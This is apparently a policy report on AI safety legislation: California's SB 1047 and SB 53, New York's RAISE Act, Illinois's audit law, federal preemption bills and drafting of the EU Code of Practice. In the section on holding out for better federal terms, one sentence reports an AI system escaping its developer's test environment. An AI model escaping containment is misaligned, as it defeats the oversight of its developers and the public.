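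The campaign then moves to the governor. On 24 September Encode AI (2025) and Design It For Us, a youth group, wrote to Newsom with 21 other organisations, many of them concerned with children's safety online. They compared AI with social media, which they said lawmakers had left alone for too long, and again drew on the report Newsom had commissioned. The letter also shows the risk of reusing old text. In one paragraph, developers report incidents to the attorney general, as in the bill's July version, although the bill now required them to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Newsom signed the bill five days later, though it is hard to know how much the letter influenced him.

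### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047 would have required more than any of the laws that followed. Its sponsors were Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a San Francisco research charity. Before training a model, a developer would have had to write safety protocols and make sure it could shut the model down. It would also have had to assess the model's risks before release and hire an outside auditor. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it would have created a state board to keep the rules up to date.

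A developer whose model caused death, injury or serious damage faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence. Since the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, the maximum penalty for a first offence was about $10 million or more.

The investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, and trade associations such as Chamber of Progress, warned that this liability would hurt small companies, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. Opponents also suggested, misleadingly, that developers could go to jail if other people misused their products.

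Transformer attributes the veto to industry pressure. Newsom himself objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards to those large models even when they did basic tasks. The sponsors could not simply redraft the bill to fit his veto message, because meeting the first objection would have widened the bill and meeting the second would have narrowed it.

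They could use Newsom's statement that "safety protocols must be adopted" and the expert group he then appointed. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed SB 1047, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of UC Berkeley. According to Transformer, the group's recommendations mostly resembled the policies Newsom had just vetoed, except that they included little on legal liability. Outside groups could comment on a draft in March 2025. Some wrote that AI auditing was still an immature field, an objection that recurred in every later dispute over audits.

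### SB 53 in July and in September

A second analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists 13 changes that Wiener made after July "to address opposition concerns". It does not identify who asked for each change, but some can be traced to the opponents' July letters. The table compares the bill as the committee amended it in July with the September text. "Trade groups" means the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies, including TechNet, a trade association of technology executives.

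| Provision | July 2025 | September 2025 | Who sought the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest penalty | $10 million | $1 million | Unclear |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, plus contractors, freelancers and unpaid advisers who work on catastrophic risk | Only employees responsible for the risk of critical incidents | Trade groups objected to calling contractors employees, but suggested a term that would have covered both |
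| Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) | Developer must always report it | Developer must report it only if someone dies or is hurt | Trade groups called the incident rules vague; who proposed this wording is unclear |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, injury or property damage | Reportable only if it causes death or injury | As above |
| Risk assessments of models in internal use | Developer publishes them | Developer sends confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services | Unclear; trade groups wanted less public detail in general |
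| Outside audit | Yearly from 2030 | None | Unclear |
| False statements about risk | Banned if materially misleading | Allowed if made in good faith and reasonable | Trade groups asked for a test of intent |
| Power to change which developers the law covers | Attorney general | Legislature, on advice from the Department of Technology | Trade groups objected to the attorney general's power |
| Revenue above which the main duties apply | $100 million | $500 million | Unclear |

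The September text cut the top penalty from $10 million to $1 million but raised the limit for minor violations. In July, the $10 million maximum applied only to a developer that had knowingly created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe, and had done so before. The limit was $1 million for a first violation of that kind and $10,000 for an innocent and harmless one, such as a late report, which a first offender had 30 days to correct. The September text has a single limit of $1 million, with the amount depending on severity. The limit for a late report is therefore a hundred times higher than in July, and trade groups complained in September about a $1 million fine for a paperwork error.

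The change to whistleblower protection matters more to evaluators. The committee pointed out that outside testers and auditors had lost their protection. The July text also barred contracts that would stop an outside risk assessor from reporting evidence of a catastrophic risk to the attorney general, and the September summary contains no such rule. The July text required developers to disclose how much access they had given outside assessors before release and how they had limited what those assessors could publish. By September, developers only had to summarise the extent of third-party involvement. Evaluators would probably have accepted much lower penalties to keep those clauses.

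OpenAI is not listed as a supporter or an opponent, but it did lobby. On 11 August its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency, Transformer reported. The final bill lets the Office of Emergency Services accept federal rules as a substitute if they are at least as strict. OpenAI may have influenced that clause, but the clause grants much less than Lehane requested.

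Even after the cuts, the trade groups opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further. They had sought a 60-day period to correct violations, and coverage based on a model's risk instead of its developer's size, but got neither. Anthropic now supported the bill, and its letter was the only argument in favour that the committee quoted in September. The cuts may have mattered most to Newsom, who received a bill without the state board, the audit or the liability that had made SB 1047 contentious.

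### New York's RAISE Act

In New York, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act, with support from Encode and others. Both houses passed it in June 2025 with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. But a New York governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it in the next session, so a campaign that has won both houses may have to defend the text again. Governor Kathy Hochul signed on those terms. The amended law lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and it has no whistleblower rules or outside audit requirement.

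It is unclear when the audit requirement was removed from New York's bill. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says New York initially passed the requirement, then dropped it after months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence". It does not name the companies or groups responsible. In July 2025 the California committee also believed that the bill New York had passed contained an audit requirement, but its footnote links to an earlier version of the bill. The committee's September analysis repeats most of the July comparison but omits the audit. New York legislators may therefore have removed the requirement before they voted, rather than in the later talks with Hochul.

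### How the audit survived in Illinois

Illinois lawmakers considered nearly four dozen AI bills at two long hearings in April 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic hired lobbyists in Springfield, the state capital, but initially favoured different bills. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had told Wired it backed the approach of SB 3444, which dealt with liability for AI catastrophes. Anthropic supported HB 4705, which combined frontier safety rules with child-protection duties for chatbots.

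Senator Mary Edly-Allen sponsored the Senate version of HB 4705 before switching to SB 315, which came out of closed negotiations and omitted the child-protection duties. In *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations*, Moore (2026) reports that she attributed the switch to "recommendations and red lines" from the talks, but does not say whose red lines they were. Anthropic had supported the child-protection version, so the objection probably came from someone else. Both companies then endorsed SB 315, including its yearly audit.

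The bill became public on 13 May. In committee that day, the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, complained that nothing in the text would stop his next-door neighbour from serving as an auditor. Within about a week, amendments specified who could do an audit, what it had to cover and how to protect company secrets. They also postponed the audit duty from 2027 to 2028 and clarified that the bill gave private citizens no right to sue. Schweikert (2026) reports in *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* that the state emergency agency, Secure AI Project, Anthropic and Senate Republicans requested the changes, but she does not say who requested which.

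TechNet was not satisfied, and its representative, Ninia Linero, told the committee on 20 May that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. But the Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 the next day, and the House passed it by 110 to 0 on 27 May, two weeks after it appeared. Daniel Didech, who led the bill in the House, told Capitol News Illinois (*Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*) that legislators had checked whether anyone could do the audits. He said they found a growing number of small specialist firms, as well as large accounting firms, and were comfortable keeping the requirement.

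The support of OpenAI and Anthropic probably helped a great deal, because it meant trade associations were fighting a duty that two of the companies most affected had accepted. The audit is also modest. The auditor checks whether a developer complies with the law and follows its own safety framework, but does not have to decide whether that framework is good enough. Secure AI Project publicly argued for the audit and helped shape the amendments that answered Curran's complaint. Encode contributed mostly indirectly, through the California law that Illinois used as a model. Because the audit has survived in only one state, nobody can tell which of these factors was decisive.

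### Whether companies wrote the text

The text of the Illinois law comes mostly from California's SB 53, although closed talks with company lobbyists raise the suspicion that the companies wrote it. Both Davis Wright Tremaine and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* trace the law closely to California's. SB 53 came from Wiener and three non-profit sponsors, who worked from the expert report, and it reached its final form after the September cuts. Moore reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took part in the Illinois negotiations, but not that either drafted the bill.

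One element of SB 53 can be traced to a company. When the California committee added the $100 million revenue threshold in July 2025, it noted that Anthropic had used the same figure in a transparency proposal published nine days before the hearing. Later amendments raised the threshold to $500 million.

The evidence supports only the weaker claim that companies influenced what these laws included and left out. In Illinois, outsiders cannot measure how much, because no public document shows who proposed which wording in the talks. Secure AI Project, a policy organisation, also requested amendments. Policy organisations that object to hidden company influence could start by publishing their own requests.

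OpenAI had a reason to support a bill much like the earlier two because it wants matching state laws to grow into a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. A group with a bill in a fourth state therefore has a good chance of company support if it copies the existing text, but each new duty it adds will probably make that support harder to win.

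### The opponents' case

Opponents' most common objection on behalf of small companies is cost. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, said in Illinois that start-ups with no lawyers on staff would have to spend scarce capital on compliance. The simplest reply is that the audit applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million.

Kudon's argument is stronger when applied to the future, when more companies will pass both thresholds. Crowell & Moring cite projections that about 30 models will exceed the computing threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Still, a company with that much revenue can afford an auditor, and a legislature can raise the revenue threshold if it begins to cover the wrong firms.

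Some opponents of SB 53 criticised the wrong text. In July, Chamber of Progress objected to the bill's $100 million threshold based on computing costs, which was in SB 1047 but not in the amended SB 53.

The complaint about vague standards is harder to dismiss. In Illinois, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and Chamber of Progress argued that requiring an audit was premature without certified auditors or agreed methods. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replied that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the requirement itself will encourage the field to grow. In *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*, Scott Wisor of Secure AI Project described the alternative to an audit as letting companies "grade their own homework". He thinks companies could use the Big Four accounting firms as auditors.

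The NYU centre concedes that some safety frameworks are too vague for a meaningful audit. A developer whose framework says it "may" consult outside experts complies whether or not it consults them. California's abandoned audit clause would have addressed this sensibly by requiring auditors to report any part of a framework that was too unclear to check.

Trade groups also warn of a patchwork of state laws. The three states use almost the same definitions, which addresses much of this concern, but their requirements still differ. For example, developers have 15 days to report most serious incidents in California but 72 hours in the other two states. Even law firms can disagree about the details. Davis Wright Tremaine gives 50 deaths or serious injuries as the threshold for a catastrophic risk in all three states, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives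 100 for New York, perhaps based on the text of the New York law before it was amended. Kudon argued that the Illinois audit broke an understanding that the first states would all follow one framework. Anthropic and OpenAI would also prefer a single federal law, but they chose to support the states while Congress had not passed one.

The trade groups' most serious objection in California was that developer size is a poor guide to risk. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek, which built an influential model with far fewer resources. The expert report also warns against thresholds based on developer size. Wider coverage, however, would bring in the small companies that Kudon wants to protect. Opponents can reasonably hold either view, but a legislator who tried to satisfy both would have little left to regulate. A sponsor can expose that conflict by asking each opponent which companies the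 bill should cover.

### Asking for too much or settling for too little

SB 1047 is the obvious example of overreach. It combined liability, a new state agency, mandatory shutdown and a ban on unreasonably risky releases, and each gave opponents something to attack. If its sponsors had asked in 2024 for what SB 53 eventually required, they might have had a law a year earlier. But Governor Newsom might have bargained them down from there, and without his veto there would have been no expert report to rely on. The failed bill may also have made SB 53 look moderate. These benefits are a poor reason to plan for a veto, because another governor might not have commissioned a report afterwards.

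The opposite danger is a law that requires only what companies already do. In early September, Transformer wrote that SB 53 would require a handful of powerful companies to publish policies and model reports that most of them already shared, though inconsistently. Supporters cited this overlap in the bill's favour. Encode said the bill codified voluntary commitments, and Anthropic wrote that it would formalise practices that Anthropic and many rivals already followed.

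Turning a promise into a legal duty has some value. A developer that breaks its own published framework now risks a penalty under California law. Anthropic argued that without the law, companies would be tempted to cut back their safety work and disclosures in order to compete. Published frameworks may also help courts decide what counts as reasonable care.

SB 53's weakness is that it sets no minimum standard for a framework's safeguards. A company may drop an inconvenient commitment if it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. The Illinois audit will not prevent this, since it measures a company against whatever framework is in force. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Schweikert that the real question is whether these laws lead to stronger ones or make a modest baseline the long-term norm.

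Sponsors can check whether a bill has been diluted before they accept the last round of amendments. They can compare it line by line with one large developer's current framework, listing what the company would have to start doing and which current practices it could no longer drop. If both lists are nearly empty, it may be better to insist on one substantial addition, as Illinois did with the audit, than to use up the legislature's attention on a bill that changes very little.

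## Deciding whether to accept a compromise on national law

Groups that helped pass the state laws now have to decide what, if anything, they would accept in return for giving up those laws. Congress can override state laws (preemption), and in June 2026 two House members proposed doing so in exchange for new federal safety duties. A group can back such a bill, press for changes, or help defeat it and wait for a better one. Some think tanks would prefer a single national rule that imposes few duties.

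### From a moratorium to a trade

The first attempt at preemption offered nothing in return. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wanted to use that summer's budget bill to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Civil-rights and consumer groups signed the National Consumer Law Center's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), which defended state action on AI in areas such as hiring, housing and healthcare. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Accountable Tech and Public Citizen collected more than 25,000 petitions in two weeks, according to MacKenzie's *Coalition Petition Effort Opposes State AI Law Preemption*. Children's safety advocates, artists and state lawmakers also objected.

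On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause, on an amendment from Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. Few senators wanted to override the states without getting something in return. But the vote is a poor guide to whether they would accept a trade, since Blackburn herself had proposed one by the following March. Her bill combined preemption with protections for children, intellectual property and conservative speech (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*).

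President Trump meanwhile tried to act without Congress. His order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Butler (2025), who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, argued in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* that an executive order alone cannot block state laws. The Commerce Department's review of state laws was still stalled in May 2026, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

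Pressure on individual states may have achieved more. In February the White House told Utah's Senate leader that a Republican's frontier safety bill was "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. A group that treats state law as its fallback has to allow for more such pressure.

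Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. It would have made large developers hire auditors licensed by CAISI, the federal testing body. Every six months, the auditors would have checked whether a developer followed the rules and whether its safety framework was good enough. The Illinois audit does not cover the second question. Penalties could have reached $1 million a day. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from Trahan's office, also lists protection for whistleblowers, including contractors, and authorisation of $100 million a year for CAISI, almost seven times its present budget.

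In return, states would have lost the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years, though not their use. Trahan's office listed the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as ones the bill would "federalize". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) says the bill's text did not distinguish federalizing a law from preempting it. The office also named California's requirement that developers summarise their training data. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) lists the Illinois law among those that would survive, but Trahan's office is the better source on her own bill.

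### The advertisements against Trahan

ARI launched its advertisements in Trahan's district on Monday 1 June, three days before the text was public. She had already announced that she was working on preemption. In *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption*, MacKenzie presents the campaign as a way to mobilise parents, artists and other constituents. In one advertisement, ARI set headlines about chatbots, suicide and a school shooting to "Amazing Grace". In the other, it used footage of 1960s civil-rights marches and told viewers that Trahan was siding with "AI oligarchs".

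These gave a misleading account of the draft, because most of the harms they showed come from AI products in use, which states could still have regulated. Brad Carson, ARI's president, conceded much of this in a newspaper article quoted in *Keller on states rights and a bizarre AI battle*. He wrote that the draft preserved general laws and many state rules on deployed products, but that this was not enough.

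ARI made a better argument in a letter that it helped to organise, signed by 203 state legislators in 42 states. The legislators warned that technology companies would "almost certainly weaponize" the clause in court against laws its drafters had not meant to override. *A New Section 230* (Carson, 2025) had made a similar point about the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Courts read that law broadly, and Congress has left it largely in place.

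Leicht admits that the bill was probably never going to pass, but he worries that other legislators who care about AI safety and are willing to make concessions for it may now expect safety groups to attack them. The public record gives this limited support. The same six House members who released the draft in June introduced its successor in July, so the campaign did not drive any of them away, but there is no way to count others who might have joined without it.

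### What changed in July

The successor, the FRONTIER Act, came out on 23 July. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes a much narrower override of state law. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports. Despite the word "new", the office says the clause targets the three existing frontier laws. The Act would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

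Other changes drew criticism. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the override no longer expired and that whistleblowers had no way to report violations. The bill also gave a new Commerce official the powers that CAISI would have held. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts an "unprepared, underpowered office".

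| Proposal | What states would lose | For how long | New federal duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Enforcement of their AI laws | Ten years | None |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws on developing AI models | Three years | Safety frameworks, incident reports, six-monthly audits |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Laws on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | No end date | Similar, with outside assessment of safety measures only for the very largest developers |
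| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Laws less protective than the federal one | Full text not released | As in July, plus wider incident reporting and audits of AI that helps to build new models |

### The case for holding out

The table is the best evidence for waiting. Within 18 months, proposals went from offering nothing in return for preemption to offering a system of audits, and the override of state law shrank at almost every step. Opposition to preemption does not explain all of this change. Trahan's co-sponsor Erin Houchin cited the escape of an AI system from its developer's test environment that same week, and the November elections changed who controls Congress. But both events also suggest that the prospects for stricter rules improve with time, as does an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice.

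A bad federal law is also harder to correct than a bad state one. Trahan defended the June draft by arguing that its three-year limit would force Congress to revisit the law, which Congress never had to do with the platform liability shield. The July bill dropped that limit, so Carson's comparison applies more to that bill than to the draft.

Another problem is that the state rules would end before federal ones replaced them. According to ARI, the override would apply at once. Officials would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) then gives the largest developers up to a year from the first suitable licence to hire an assessor. A bill passed in early 2027 could therefore cancel the Illinois audit, due in January 2028, before any federal assessment had begun.

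### The case for taking the deal

Supporters can reply that the state laws are weaker than their defenders imply. Even *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), says that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately. An assessor under the FRONTIER Act would at least have to judge whether they do, with access to staff and unredacted records. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" in a collection of endorsements that Trahan's office published.

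The gain is smaller than it first appears. The bill's section on assessments penalises a developer that fails to hire an assessor, withholds records or does not respond to the findings, but it sets no penalty for a bad assessment. An assessor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary decides whether to act.

Waiting for a better law is also risky. Three states cannot suspend a dangerous model nationwide, and the administration is trying to weaken the laws they have. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks AI companies may be able to fully automate their own research as soon as 2027. If so, a better law in 2029 could do much less good than a flawed one now. Leicht's concern about partisanship is another reason not to wait, since a bill with sponsors from both parties is hard to assemble and easy to lose.

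The case for accepting a compromise is strongest for a group that cares mainly about catastrophic risk and doubts that the states will pass much stricter laws, and weaker for one that expects California to pass a stricter law next year.

### One light national rule

The White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Under its framework, states could not regulate AI development or penalise developers for what other people do with their products, according to Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026), Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute warned that a patchwork of state laws could disrupt innovation at a critical time. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, another think tank that favours lighter rules, said in the same article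 that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits.

The argument for a single national rule is strong for frontier models. A developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so California's rules on training affect people who have no vote there. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose bill the White House opposed, wants states to keep regulating children's safety and fraud. But he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

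Supporters of a light national rule often confuse the argument for a light rule with the separate argument for a single one. Alliance for the Future's *After Reconciliation* compares AI with aviation safety and nuclear research, which nobody would leave to individual states. The federal government regulates aviation heavily, so the comparison supports a single rule but not a light one.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions.

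Some in this camp have accepted more oversight than the White House wants. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praised the FRONTIER Act as "light-touch" because private assessors would adapt to new technology faster than fixed rules. If other groups on the right agree, the two sides could reach a deal without either giving up its position entirely.

### What a broad coalition costs

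The alliance that defeated the moratorium included groups with little interest in frontier risk. Leicht argues that most of its members, such as child-safety groups and unions, would never give up state powers in exchange for narrow AI safety rules. The unions' response so far supports his argument. The June draft would have required employers to disclose AI's role in mass layoffs, but the leaders of the American Federation of Teachers and the flight attendants' union still rejected it with a "hard no".

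Public Knowledge, a consumer group, opposed the June draft because its override of state law was too broad, but offered to work on it. After the sponsors limited the override to catastrophic risk, the group called the new bill the best proposal so far, according to *ICYMI*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Because the group had objected to what states would lose, tougher safety duties alone would probably not have won it over.

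ARI and 19 other organisations wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), set three minimum demands:

1. The government, and not the companies, sets binding safety standards.
2. Independent evaluations and audits of advanced models are mandatory.
3. Federal law is a floor, and states may add to it.

No union signed the letter. Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies signed, although it left child-safety rules for chatbots out of the minimum. Encode and Public Knowledge also signed, after welcoming a House bill that clearly did not meet the third demand.

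The third demand is stricter than ARI's own position. ARI's paper on a federal framework says the group would accept an override limited to functions such as catastrophic-risk testing, provided the federal law met ARI's other conditions. A Senate negotiator who read only the letter would not know that. Joint demands make a coalition look larger and firmer, but they can hide the terms individual members would accept. A group can partly avoid this by also publishing its own terms, as ARI did.

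Groups on both sides of the FRONTIER Act already agree that state laws should remain in force until their federal replacements are ready. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which praised the bill in Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*, wants this change. ARI's complaint about the gap between state laws and their replacements implies the same position.

### The votes after November 2026

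Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them at least 259 House seats to 173 and a Senate majority of 56 to 44 from January. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end a filibuster, the delaying tactic that lets a minority block a vote. Overriding a presidential veto requires a two-thirds vote in each house.

| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees |
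|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | None |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 31 |

Wiblin thinks a bill could probably get 60 Senate votes, because Republicans such as Josh Hawley and John Kennedy have pushed for action on AI. But Trump opposes binding AI regulation, and Wiblin thinks overriding a veto would be very hard at today's level of concern, at least for rules strong enough to be useful. Trump also wants preemption of state laws, which Democrats can now block in either house. Unless many Republican votes shift, a major law therefore needs terms that both Trump and the Democrats can accept, most obviously safety duties in exchange for some preemption.

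Trahan has moved away from that trade since the election. On 19 November she released an outline with what she calls floor preemption, which would let more protective state laws survive. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Holding out has produced a text much closer to the September demands, but it may have no Republican sponsor and a smaller chance of Trump's signature.

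A federal floor also requires someone to decide whether state or federal law is more protective, a question raised by Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). For example, a state might require faster incident reports than the federal law but impose much lower penalties. The state could lose its faster deadline if courts compared the laws as a whole, whereas comparing each provision separately would leave developers with the mixture of rules that preemption was meant to end.

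Smaller measures can avoid this dispute if Congress adds them to must-pass bills, such as the annual defence bill and government funding bills, which a president can hardly veto. Wiblin's first candidate is proper funding for CAISI. He also thinks whistleblower protection and incident reporting could win supermajorities. Leaders of both parties in the House already support adding limits on chip exports to this year's defence bill. Must-pass bills can also include preemption, as the 2025 budget bill did with Cruz's clause, so groups on every side need someone reading these bills until the final vote.

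## Working with regulators once a law is in force

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, but it leaves open which tests to run and who should run them. Officials settle such questions after a law has passed, with advice from companies and others who have time to contribute. Few voters notice this work, though it can decide whether a legal duty has any practical effect.

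### Ways in

| Route | What it demands | What influence it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Written consultation | Someone with legal and technical knowledge who can answer long questionnaires | Can correct errors and fill gaps, but officials rarely explain what they did with a comment |
| Drafting group | One or two people for most of a year, able to respond quickly to new drafts | Can change the wording while the text is open |
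| Advisory body | A named expert for a fixed term, with time for meetings and written opinions | Mostly advice on subjects that officials choose |
| Technical contract | Specialist staff, the capacity to bid and no serious conflict of interest | Can shape methods and evidence, but the agency sets the question |
| Secondment | Lending a skilled member of staff to the agency | Daily contact with decisions, but the person answers to the agency |
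| Complaint to an enforcer | Evidence of a specific breach, and a legal right to complain | Can start an investigation if the enforcer agrees |

Written consultations are the easiest to join. According to *AI Governance* (2025), a report on civil society by the French think tank Renaissance Numérique, they need little coordination, but a questionnaire can run to dozens of pages of very precise questions. A small group will usually do better to answer only the few questions where it knows something officials don't.

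Technical contracts give an organisation more direct access to the evidence. The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, as the Future of Life Institute explains in its guide to enforcement of the Act. An evaluator that takes such work should agree beforehand on what it may publish, because a government can withhold the results, as the White House has done with CAISI's results since June.

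Secondments carry a political risk. The Horizon Institute's fellows in Congress and federal agencies supplied scarce expertise, but their presence also led critics to allege infiltration. The lending organisation also loses the person's work during the secondment and cannot legitimately tell them what to advise.

### Drafting the Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice is the best case for judging what outside groups can achieve at this stage. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers choose whether to sign it.

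In September 2024 the Commission appointed 13 experts to write the Code. Other participants commented through surveys, plenary sessions and four working groups. Nearly 1,000 stakeholders took part, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels campaign group, investigated the process with LobbyControl. Their more critical account, *Coded for Privileged Access*, reports that nearly 400 organisations were approved, out of more than 1,000 stakeholders who expressed interest. Both participation figures could be right if the figure of nearly 1,000 counts individuals.

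The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and took comments on each. They missed the 2 May 2025 deadline, and the final text came out on 10 July, about three weeks before developers' duties began.

The chairs of the working groups also invited developers to dedicated workshops. Nearly half of the companies on the reported list were American, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. The other 350 or so organisations had no access to these workshops. Sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that participants did not receive the minutes, despite a commitment to share them.

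In the meetings open to everyone, participants submitted questions beforehand through Slido, an online polling tool, and voted on them. The AI Office normally considered the ten with the most votes. Participants could not unmute themselves or send comments. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a rights organisation, said they could respond to a speaker only with emojis.

The timetable made things worse for small groups, which often had one or two people to follow the entire process. Participants had to apply to speak about a document before they had seen it. The third draft arrived nearly a month late and without notice. Civil society organisations had long asked for a workshop of their own and got one only after that draft. According to van der Geest, officials told them that only minor changes were possible by then.

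*Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels". This is hard to accept, because the drafters' introduction to the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists provider workshops as a source of feedback, separate from the survey and the working groups.

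There is a reasonable case for holding such workshops, though it does not justify withholding the minutes. Developers know what a test costs and whether it is feasible, and a voluntary code achieves little if they refuse to sign. Google, for its part, complained that other stakeholders heavily outweighed developers. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a European think tank, thought the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the AI Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society at all.

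In June 2025, Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* made the more serious allegation that leading US companies had exclusive access to the latest version of the text. Other participants had submitted their final comments at the end of March. If the allegation is true, only those companies could respond to the last changes.

The campaigners also objected to the AI Office's contractors, which were the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the Brussels think tank CEPS. Insiders said the contractors prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award, and Intellera belonged to Accenture. CEPS's corporate members, who paid €15,000–30,000 a year, included Google, Meta and Microsoft. Euronews (2025) reported that the two campaign groups were taking the matter to the European Ombudsman,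 who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. Still, whoever summarises hundreds of comments affects what the drafters read. A think tank should publish its income from the affected companies before it bids for this work.

### Outside evaluation in the Code

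The drafters included independent testing from the first draft. By the third, they wanted developers of the most advanced models to obtain outside risk assessments before release, unless a model could be deemed sufficiently safe, and to allow more outside testing afterwards. Companies resisted, but a non-profit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the pushback on external evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". This weaker resistance may have helped the proposal survive.

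The final Code still calls for outside evaluation before release, unless the model resembles one already considered safe or the developer could not find suitable evaluators, the two exceptions CSIS pointed out. This evaluation covers the model, which is narrower than the outside assessment of risks that the third draft called for. After release, developers are supposed to give suitable evaluators free access and not retaliate against them for publishing their findings.

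Developers are thus expected to arrange outside testing, a provision that legislators in California and New York had removed from their bills. But this does not guarantee that a developer will hire an evaluator. The exception for developers that search for an evaluator and fail to find one is a particular problem, because it excuses them when evaluators are scarce. Evaluators can make this exception harder to use by publishing their qualifications, capacity and prices.

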